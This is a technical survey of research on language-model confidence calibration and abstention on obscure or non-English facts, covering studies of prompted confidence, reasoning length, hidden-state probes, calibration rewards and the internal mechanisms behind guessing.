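Subjects like medicine and law are well covered on the web. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on facts that models are much less likely to have seen. The experiments used Marathi, the main language of the Indian state of Maharashtra.

The model first saw only the question and was told to estimate its chance of solving it without trying to do so. It then answered, reasoning step by step. Finally, it saw the question and its own answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The English questions were 750 from TriviaQA, 500 on mathematics from an online forum, and 400 logic riddles.

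| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

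Asking for confidence after the answer usually gave better results than asking before it, especially in mathematics, where the confidence Claude stated beforehand ranked its answers no better than chance. On logic, however, both of Claude's scores got worse. Kale limited outputs to 450 tokens, which may have cut off some longer solutions and made the mathematics and logic figures worse than they would be in normal use. The limit should matter little for trivia, where answers are short.

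Kale used two kinds of Marathi questions to separate the effects of language and knowledge. The first were machine translations of all the English questions, which native speakers spot-checked. The second were 201 new questions that three native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports published before the models' knowledge cutoffs. One asks where in the city of Nashik a tribunal halted tree-felling in 2022. The table shows ECE for the factual questions.

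| Model | Confidence | English trivia | Translated trivia | Local questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | before answering | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4 | after answering | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | before answering | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | after answering | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.255 |

Translation changed ECE only slightly, by between −0.016 and +0.051 across trivia, mathematics and logic, and the largest increases were Claude's on trivia. ECE rose much more on the local questions. For confidence given before answering, it was more than twice as high on the local questions as on English trivia for GPT-5.4, and more than five times as high for Claude.

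When the models stated their confidence before answering the local questions, AUROC was 0.521 for GPT-5.4 and 0.558 for Claude, which is close to guessing. GPT-5.4's score was only slightly lower than its 0.567 on English trivia, which had a margin of error of 0.053. The clearest change was therefore in calibration. Correcting the calibration would still reveal little about which answers were wrong, because the stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

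Kale suggests that asking a model for its confidence before it answers, which takes less compute, may be enough for factual questions, because asking afterwards barely changed ECE on English trivia. But on the local questions, asking afterwards lowered ECE by 0.134 for GPT-5.4 and 0.123 for Claude. A system that uses confidence stated before answering to decide when to look something up would be relying on it for the questions where it is least accurate.

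Kale cautions that the gap can't be attributed to locality alone, because the local and translated questions differ in several other ways. The local questions are about details of news reports, which would be obscure in any language. Native speakers also marked the local answers by hand and gave partial credit, whereas answers to the translated questions were scored by the benchmarks' own matching rules. A fairer comparison would use equally obscure news questions from an English-speaking region, marked in the same way as the local ones.

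Kale also had two annotators sort 200 wrong answers from across the experiments by type of error. Answers with invented facts had the highest average confidence, 0.837 before answering and 0.758 after. However, answers went into this category only if the model stated the invented facts confidently, and errors in which it hedged went into another, so some of the difference in confidence follows from the definitions.

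### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many current models reason at length before answering, which gives them a chance to detect their own uncertainty. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with versions that don't reason at length. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. The table shows results for two of these model pairs on TriviaQA and on a harder set of factual questions drawn from Natural Questions.

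| Models | Questions | ECE, ordinary | ECE, reasoning | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill | TriviaQA | 0.129 | 0.042 | 0.769 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill | harder set | 0.297 | 0.195 | 0.720 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | TriviaQA | 0.084 | 0.029 | 0.675 | 0.777 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | harder set | 0.246 | 0.209 | 0.643 | 0.721 |

Higher accuracy doesn't explain the improvement, because both reasoning models were less accurate than their partners on the harder set. Even with reasoning, though, confidence fell less than accuracy. R1-Distill's accuracy was 24 points lower on the harder set than on TriviaQA, while its average confidence was at most 8 points lower if it was overconfident throughout the harder set.

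The benefit seems to come from considering alternatives. Yoon and colleagues had another model remove every detour and reversal from R1-Distill's reasoning. ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning. Making the models continue reasoning after they had finished did not reliably help.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, varied how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini reasoned. On graduate-level science questions, more reasoning raised accuracy and lowered ECE. On SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions, it barely raised accuracy and raised ECE by much more. On questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, going from low to high effort raised average confidence, and therefore ECE, by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

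These results are compatible with those of Yoon and colleagues, who mainly compared reasoning with little or no reasoning, whereas Mei and colleagues compared more reasoning with less. Reasoning can expose a mistake in a calculation or bring up a rival answer, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. A longer argument for a wrong answer may also make that answer look better supported.

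Mei and colleagues had a fresh copy of each model look for flaws in the reasoning. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

Results from other kinds of task are also mixed. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025), models that reasoned at length on problems with many solutions lowered their confidence as the problems got harder, but models that reasoned briefly did not. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), newer models, including GPT-5.2, gave ranges that were supposed to contain the true value of a quantity 95% of the time but contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. More reasoning made the ranges wider but did not significantly improve them.

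*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested how well models could guess climate scientists' confidence in statements from United Nations climate reports. Longer reasoning made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimate the scientists' confidence. This is weak evidence about the model's confidence in its own answers, though people sometimes cite the paper to show that reasoning harms calibration. Web search helped far more than reasoning did. Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed the scientists' rating correctly for 48.7% of statements without search and 89.3% with it, perhaps because the search could find the reports themselves.

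## Estimators trained to predict a model's errors

Trained estimators need example answers marked right or wrong, unlike methods that use token probabilities, repeated answers or prompted ratings. These estimators are usually well calibrated on new questions of the same kind as their training examples. On other subjects, they can often still rank answers to some extent by how likely they are to be correct, but their confidence can be far too high or far too low, depending mostly on what they were trained on.

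### Learning to predict "I know"

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained base models of several sizes on TriviaQA to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. Each question appeared in the training set 30 times, once for each attempt to answer it, labeled by whether that attempt was right.

The copies act as a soft label, a target between 0 and 1. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the question adds this much to the training loss, where $c$ is the estimate:

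$$-20\ln c-10\ln(1-c)$$

The loss is lowest where $20/c=10/(1-c)$, which gives $c=2/3$. An extra output produces the estimate from the last token of the question, and training adjusted the whole model along with this output. Kadavath and colleagues also tried having the model write its estimate as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated. The researchers then applied the estimator from the largest model to other tasks without further training. In LAMBADA, the model has to supply the missing last word of a passage, and in the Python task it has to write short programs. The table compares this estimator with a second one, trained on the first four tasks listed. Neither was trained on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

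| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The estimator trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions even better than it ranked trivia questions, perhaps because a long multiplication is obviously harder than a short sum. On LAMBADA and GSM8K it was only modestly better than guessing. Larger models generally transferred better.

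When the estimates were off in level, they were mostly too low, whereas classifiers usually become overconfident when their inputs change. On LAMBADA, the estimator gave low values to nearly everything. Its Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 0.5 would get. A system that used these estimates to decide when to look something up would have done so far too often.

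Whether an estimator is underconfident can depend on its training tasks. On GSM8K, the estimator trained only on trivia was mostly underconfident, while the one trained on four tasks was overconfident, even though it ranked the problems better. The Brier scores on GSM8K make the estimators look better than they are, because the model failed most of these problems and any low estimate scores well on a failure.

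### Self-knowledge or general difficulty

An estimator could do well on trivia just by learning which questions are hard for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) for two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. Model A had been pretrained on four passes over a high-quality collection of text, and model B on one pass over the same collection mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. A alone got 650 of the TriviaQA test questions right, and B alone got 826 right. The table shows the average P(IK) on each group.

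| Estimator | Only A was right | Only B was right |
|---|---|---|
| A's P(IK) | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| B's P(IK) | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each estimator gave higher values to the questions its own model got right. If the estimators had learned only how difficult questions are in general, both should have given higher values to the same group, so each had learned something about its own model. But the difference was only 5 to 7 points, while an estimator that predicted perfectly would have been close to 1 on the group its model got right and close to 0 on the other.

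In a second experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained both A and B to predict B's results, and B did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. When they trained both to predict A's results, each reached 0.863. A different model can therefore learn to predict a model's errors almost as well as the model itself can, which suggests that the estimator relies mainly on general difficulty. The two models shared part of their training text, so the test may understate how much models differ. Still, such an estimator is better suited to detecting questions that look obscure than to detecting gaps in one particular model's knowledge.

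P(IK) responds to information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the estimator had been trained only on questions without added context. Hints for mathematics problems also raised P(IK), and misleading hints distorted it somewhat.

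### Probes on hidden states

Training a whole model to estimate its own accuracy is expensive. A probe leaves the model unchanged and uses its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. In a model with 7 billion parameters, such a list typically has about 4,000 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

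$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers, and training on marked examples sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. If the probe uses the last token of the question, it needs less computation than generating one token of an answer.

Several recent experiments confirm that a model's hidden states contain information about whether it will answer correctly before the answer begins. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used general trivia questions to train linear probes to predict success in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions better than the models' stated confidence did. Some of this signal may come from whether the model recognises a name in the question.

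Probes can also pick up superficial cues. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether a program will pass its tests, but prompt length alone gives 0.657. The paper therefore also tests probes after removing the part of the hidden states that can be linearly predicted from prompt length. A cue like length may relate to correctness quite differently in another domain.

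Errors are harder to predict when a model reasons at length, presumably because the hidden state at the end of the question comes before most of the reasoning. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), linear probes had an AUROC of only 0.64 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, when it reasoned at length. A small neural network reached 0.76 but was worse than the linear probe at predicting the exact success rate.

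Yang and colleagues ran the most complete test of transfer. For three models, they trained probes on each of seven sets of questions and tested each probe on all seven. They scored each probe by the mean squared difference between its estimate and the share of 100 attempts that the model got right, so a perfect probe would score 0. These scores are not comparable with ordinary Brier scores, which also include the randomness of single answers. The table shows some of the results for Olmo 3 7B. MATH is a set of competition problems.

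| Trained on | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.138 | 0.155 | 0.121 |
| SimpleQA | 0.334 | 0.013 | 0.534 | 0.451 | 0.319 |
| GSM8K | 0.292 | 0.604 | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.114 |
| MATH | 0.263 | 0.481 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.127 |
| MMLU | 0.206 | 0.235 | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.100 |
| *Model's accuracy* | *0.49* | *0.02* | *0.93* | *0.90* | *0.70* |

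Yang and colleagues conclude that probes transfer reasonably well within a subject, especially mathematics, but inconsistently across subjects. The accuracies in the last row explain much of this. The SimpleQA probe was trained on questions that the model almost always gets wrong, and the GSM8K probe on questions that it almost always gets right. Each did worst on the other's questions. In GPT-OSS-20B, the GSM8K probe scored 0.863 on SimpleQA. A constant prediction of 0.96, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, would have scored between 0.84 and 0.88, so what the probe learned from GSM8K did not help it on SimpleQA.

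This also makes the transfer within mathematics less impressive. The model answers at least 90% of the questions in both GSM8K and MATH correctly, so a probe can score well on both by giving every answer a high value. A probe that always gave the model's accuracy on the dataset would score at most 0.06 on GSM8K and 0.09 on MATH.

The move from TriviaQA to SimpleQA is more informative, because SimpleQA has the same kind of question but about much more obscure facts. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.04. The trivia probe's average confidence was close to 0.65 on TriviaQA, and its score of 0.089 on SimpleQA implies an average of at most 0.34 there. The probe's confidence therefore fell on the obscure questions, and it transferred far better than a constant confidence would have.

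On SimpleQA, probes probably help mostly by lowering average confidence. Even probes trained on SimpleQA ranked its questions poorly. The rank correlation between their estimates and the actual success rate was 0.03 to 0.16 across the three models, compared with 0.63 to 0.64 on TriviaQA. The models gave so few right answers that the probes had little to rank, but these probes' low error still comes mainly from predicting failure on nearly every question.

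Training an estimator on several subjects removes the worst failures. A probe trained on both TriviaQA and GSM8K did about as well on each as a probe trained on that dataset alone. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, the mixture helped for one model and hurt for the other two. Mixed training data also helped the random-forest calibrator that Kamath, Jia and Liang built in 2020. An estimator still needs training examples that resemble the questions it will be used on.

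### Rewarding honest confidence

The last approach trains the model to state a good estimate itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for badly chosen confidence. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ the stated confidence, the reward is

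$$R=y-(c-y)^2$$

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) penalizes each answer by its Brier score. A confident right answer receives a reward close to 1, a confident wrong answer receives one close to −1, and a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 receives 0.

A short calculation shows that honesty maximises the Brier part. Suppose that an answer is right with probability $p$. The expected penalty is then

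$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

Only the first term on the right depends on the stated confidence, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $c=p$. Overstating or understating confidence lowers the expected reward.

The model also can't gain by giving bad answers. If it reports its confidence honestly, its expected total reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, which increases with $p$, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the correctness term, the expected reward would be $-p(1-p)$, and a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn as much as a right answer with a confidence of 1.

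Some proper scoring rules fail in this formula. If the penalty were the negative log-likelihood, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn $0.5-\ln 2\approx-0.19$ on average, less than the 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong. Damani and colleagues show that a suitably weighted bounded scoring rule avoids this problem.

The calculation shows which behaviour earns the highest reward on the training questions. Like the theorem about pretraining, it gives no guarantee for other kinds of questions.

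### What the reward does on other subjects

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty in writing and then stated its confidence. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

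The comparison includes a model trained with the correctness reward alone. For that model, two outside estimators were also trained on HotpotQA: a linear probe and a separate classifier that was itself a full language model.

| Method | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
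| Correctness reward, probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Correctness reward, classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Judging by its accuracy and ECE, the model trained with the correctness reward alone stated a confidence of almost exactly 1 throughout. RLCR was much better calibrated, with about the same accuracy. On the other sets, its gain over the base model came partly from better distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, since AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.68. It did this almost as well on those sets as on HotpotQA, but its calibration was much worse, with an ECE seven times as high.

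Some of the remaining error was overconfidence. When the RLCR model gave several different answers to the same question, at most one could be right, but on unfamiliar datasets its confidences in those answers often added up to more than 1. On HotpotQA, the totals stayed close to 1.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on the other sets rose only from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding the analysis to the model trained for correctness lowered its ECE from 0.46 to 0.39.

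RLCR's advantage over outside estimators is less clear when training uses mathematics. The separate classifier had a better AUROC than RLCR on mathematics, 0.78 against 0.67. On five other datasets, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.55, close to guessing, and RLCR's fell to 0.60, while RLCR's ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.25. A variant that was first trained to imitate 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis did better on those datasets, with an AUROC of 0.66 and an ECE of 0.18, but its accuracy there was 7 points lower than RLCR's.

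Later methods build on the same reward. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning.

### From mathematics to obscure facts

*CALIBER*, published in June 2026 by Cohere Labs, trains a model to state its confidence twice in each reply, once before the reasoning and once after the answer. The target for the first confidence is the share of the model's attempts at the question that were right. The target for the second is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The model earns a reward for each confidence, based on the squared difference from its target, and another for answering correctly.

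The training set had 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The tests used GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and scored the confidence that models stated after answering. The table compares two models before and after CALIBER training. The last column gives the Brier score the trained model would have had if it had always stated its accuracy on that set as its confidence.

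| Model and test set | Accuracy | ECE, before and after | AUROC, before and after | Brier, after | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GPQA | 0.38 | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.05 | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 0.163 | 0.048 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.58 | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
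| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.57 | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.05 | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

The smaller model's large improvement on GPQA came entirely from lower average confidence. Its AUROC did not change, and its Brier score was slightly worse than that of a constant prediction. Although its confidence training used only mathematics, the larger model also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, on GPQA and especially on TriviaQA, where its AUROC rose by 0.26.

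On SimpleQA, both models improved in both respects but stayed badly overconfident. Training lowered the smaller model's average confidence from about 0.77 to about 0.35, still far above its accuracy of 0.05. On TriviaQA, the same trained model had an average confidence between 0.55 and 0.71. Its accuracy was 58 points lower on SimpleQA than on TriviaQA, but its average confidence was at most 37 points lower, a pattern also seen in classifiers.

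Good calibration on the training subject can be misleading. One method tested for comparison with CALIBER trains only the confidence stated before reasoning. On mathematics, the larger model trained this way had an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508, so it was stating nearly the same confidence every time. Its accuracy fell from 0.83 on mathematics to 0.05 on SimpleQA, while its average confidence stayed at about 0.8.

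The choice of targets also mattered more after the shift. Swapping the two targets made the smaller model's calibration slightly better on mathematics but worse on all three new sets. On SimpleQA, its ECE was 0.529 with the targets swapped and 0.296 with CALIBER. A possible reason is that predicting success from the question alone teaches the model to recognise difficult questions, but the experiments do not test this directly.

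### Raising entropy instead of rewarding accuracy

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, start from the problem that a temperature fitted on one kind of data often fails on another. In their test on multiple-choice exam questions, a version of Llama 3.1 had an ECE of 0.178 before correction. A temperature of 2.18, fitted on similar questions, lowered this to 0.022. Fitting on general instructions instead gave a temperature of 0.53, which raised confidence and increased ECE to 0.251.

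Their remedy, from August 2026, changes the training to work at two levels. The lower level fine-tunes the model on correct answers, using a loss in which every token in the vocabulary has its own adjustable temperature and offset. The upper level, which needs no marked answers, adjusts those temperatures and offsets to make the model's predictions on other questions as spread out (high in entropy) as possible. A constraint keeps the lower level's loss close to its minimum so that the model doesn't become uncertain about everything.

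In the test that came closest to covering unfamiliar facts, Jin and colleagues trained four models on PopQA and tested them on 300 TriviaQA questions. They measured confidence as the agreement among 20 sampled answers.

| Model | ECE, original | ECE, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.111 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.074 | 0.037 |
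| Average | 0.085 | 0.067 |

Two models improved and two barely changed. With 300 questions, chance alone can easily move measured accuracy by two or three points, so the average gain of 0.018 is weak evidence. TriviaQA is the more familiar of the two sets, so training on it and testing on the other set would be more informative about rare facts.

Since the method works by spreading out predictions, the gain probably comes mainly from lower average confidence. Jin and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the models also got better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When they trained Mistral 7B on general instructions and tested it on exam questions, ECE fell from 0.335 to 0.082, but accuracy also fell, from 0.60 to 0.52. Three repetitions with different random seeds gave an average ECE of 0.149 with a standard deviation of 0.121, so calibration can vary widely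 between training runs.

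## Why models guess on unfamiliar questions

Many models give a specific wrong answer to an obscure question when they lack the right one, instead of abstaining. Researchers have traced this to the examples and rewards used in fine-tuning, to a mechanism inside the network that responds to familiar names, and to tests that give no credit for abstaining. These explanations are largely compatible. Pretraining leaves gaps in a model's knowledge, the network partly detects those gaps, and later training determines whether the model guesses or abstains.

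### The fallback a model learns in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data often includes questions that the base model can't answer, such as the birthplace of an obscure footballer. Training still adjusts the model to lower its loss on them. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that the model learns a "blind guess" for all such examples, and falls back on it when it later meets another unfamiliar question. The blind guess is the one distribution over responses that gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar examples:

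$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in D_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, $x_i$ is a question, $s_i$ is its target answer or reward, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The distribution $P$ does not depend on the question.

Suppose the right answer is B for half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice examples and C for the other half. A model that spreads its probability evenly over A, B, C and D has a loss of $\ln 4\approx 1.39$ on each example. If it instead puts half on B and half on C, its loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, the lowest average loss possible for a model that gives the same probabilities on every example.

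Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama 2 7B on MMLU, the exam-style test. They measured a question's unfamiliarity by how little probability the base model gave to the right letter before fine-tuning. In the first version's training data, the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second version's, the unfamiliar questions all had B or C as the answer. Both versions favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first version's probabilities approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

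This fallback affects calibration. If the right answers to unfamiliar test questions are spread evenly across the four options, a model that falls back on an even spread is right 25% of the time, which matches its confidence of 0.25. A model that splits its probability evenly between B and C is also right 25% of the time, but its confidence is 0.5. Fine-tuning examples can therefore make a model overconfident on an unfamiliar subject quite different from their own.

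Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each TriviaQA question was to a base model by sampling 12 answers and counting the wrong ones. They then trained three versions of the model. The version trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The version trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more often as questions became less familiar. The third version was trained on "I don't know" just as often, but without regard to familiarity, and its behaviour did not change with familiarity. To teach a model when to abstain, examples of abstention therefore have to match the gaps in its own knowledge.

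The formula can't be literally true of open questions, because a model with a single fixed guess would sometimes answer a birthplace question with the name of a film. The model presumably uses the question to choose a type of answer and guesses within that type. GPT-3.5 Turbo tends to give the same well-known cities as the birthplaces of basketball players, which would fit this explanation. The TriviaQA experiment can't confirm it, since it only sorted answers into right, wrong and "I don't know". Kang and colleagues also caution that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar.

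### When a guess earns more than an abstention

In reinforcement learning, the best blind guess depends on the rewards. Suppose that a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 3. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns on average

$$2p-3(1-p)=5p-3$$

If abstaining loses 3 points, as a wrong answer does, guessing is better for any $p$ above 0, but if abstaining scores 0, guessing is better only when $p$ is above 0.6. A random choice among four options has $p=0.25$ and scores −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

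Kang and colleagues trained models with both sets of rewards, on MMLU with a fifth option for abstaining and on TriviaQA. As questions became less familiar, the models increasingly guessed if abstaining was penalized as much as a wrong answer, and increasingly abstained if it carried no penalty. Only the reward for abstaining differed, so this is direct evidence that rewards can determine whether a model guesses, although it comes from a single small base model.

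The same fallback appeared in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues trained some to predict whether an answer was correct. The reward models gave unfamiliar answers high scores if the unfamiliar examples in training had all been correct, and low scores if those examples had all been wrong, regardless of whether the new answers were right. These reward models are effectively trained estimators, so a similar fallback may be one reason the probes in Yang and colleagues' experiments depended so heavily on their training questions.

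A reward model that overrates unfamiliar claims can teach a language model to invent more of them. To avoid this, Kang and colleagues trained a reward model on answers sampled from its own base model. Those answers are mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so the reward model learned to give low scores to answers on such subjects. The researchers compared it with a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers by using each to train a language model to write biographies and plot summaries. The table shows the share of each language model's claims that were true.

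| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reward model trained on its own base model's answers | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The last method produced shorter and vaguer answers on unfamiliar subjects. It produced far fewer false claims than the other methods and no fewer true ones.

### The fallback in ordinary networks

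Networks without pretraining have a similar fallback. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, an earlier paper by Kang and three colleagues, reports that predictions on unusual inputs drift towards a constant. This constant is often close to the single output that would give the lowest average loss if the network used it for every training example. For a classifier, that output is the frequency of each category in the training set, so with ten equally common categories it is a probability of 0.1 for each.

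The drift appeared in image networks and in a text classifier for product reviews. According to Kang and colleagues, it happens because unusual inputs produce smaller activations in the network's later layers. The output then depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input.

In some experiments, the networks predicted the reward for each choice, which was 1 for the right category, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common categories, a blind guess has an average reward of $0.1-4\times 0.9=-3.5$, so the networks' fallback is to abstain.

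When an ordinary neural network gets an unfamiliar input, it falls back on an output that reflects all of its training data. A classifier trained on balanced categories therefore has low confidence on such inputs. A fine-tuned language model's fallback reflects only the fine-tuning examples that were unfamiliar to it. If those examples paired unfamiliar questions with a specific answer, the model may give that answer to other unfamiliar questions.

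A network's confidence can drift lower and still be too high. On distorted images, Ovadia and colleagues found that accuracy fell faster than confidence, which left the networks overconfident. The drift also has exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to mislead the network.

### How a network registers unfamiliar names

A model can learn to abstain on unfamiliar questions only if something inside it distinguishes them from familiar ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break each hidden state down into a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction may represent a recognisable property of the text.

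Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then compared how often each direction was active on known and unknown names. The directions that best separated the two were in the middle layers, and some worked for all four types of entity. One was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", while another was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on "20 Angry Men".

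To test whether these directions affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the hidden states of the chat version while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. The smaller model refused some of the questions without any change, and nearly all of them when the direction for unknown names was added. That direction also made it refuse a question about a famous player. Adding the direction for known names reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown.

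The added directions were about twice as large as the hidden states, so the model may not have been working normally. Removing a direction is a better test. When Ferrando and colleagues changed the smaller model's weights so it could no longer use the direction for unknown names, refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues found the directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, yet the directions controlled refusals in the chat model. They infer that fine-tuning used an existing mechanism. This would help explain the TriviaQA results of Kang and colleagues, because "I don't know" labels match a signal the base model already has only when they are placed according to familiarity.

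Researchers at Anthropic described a related mechanism in a 2025 study of circuits, the groups of components that work together inside a model. In their account, a model refuses to answer by default, but a familiar name can switch off that refusal. A model could then invent an answer when it recognises a person's name but doesn't know the fact in question. That would fit the results of Huang and colleagues, whose post-trained models made the most confident errors about obscure subjects, but not the most obscure ones.

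Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why a model may answer even when its internal states indicate that it should abstain. They took the score of the most likely token that could begin an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely token that could begin an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know". A positive difference means the model leans towards answering, and the sign of the difference matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

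Researchers tested ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions with no definite answer and on questions whose supporting text was missing. The margin in favour of answering over abstaining was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but it was still positive for 27% of them. In a typical model, about 5% of the components had a clear causal effect on this margin. Components that pushed towards answering generally acted in earlier layers than those that pushed towards abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the lean towards answering.

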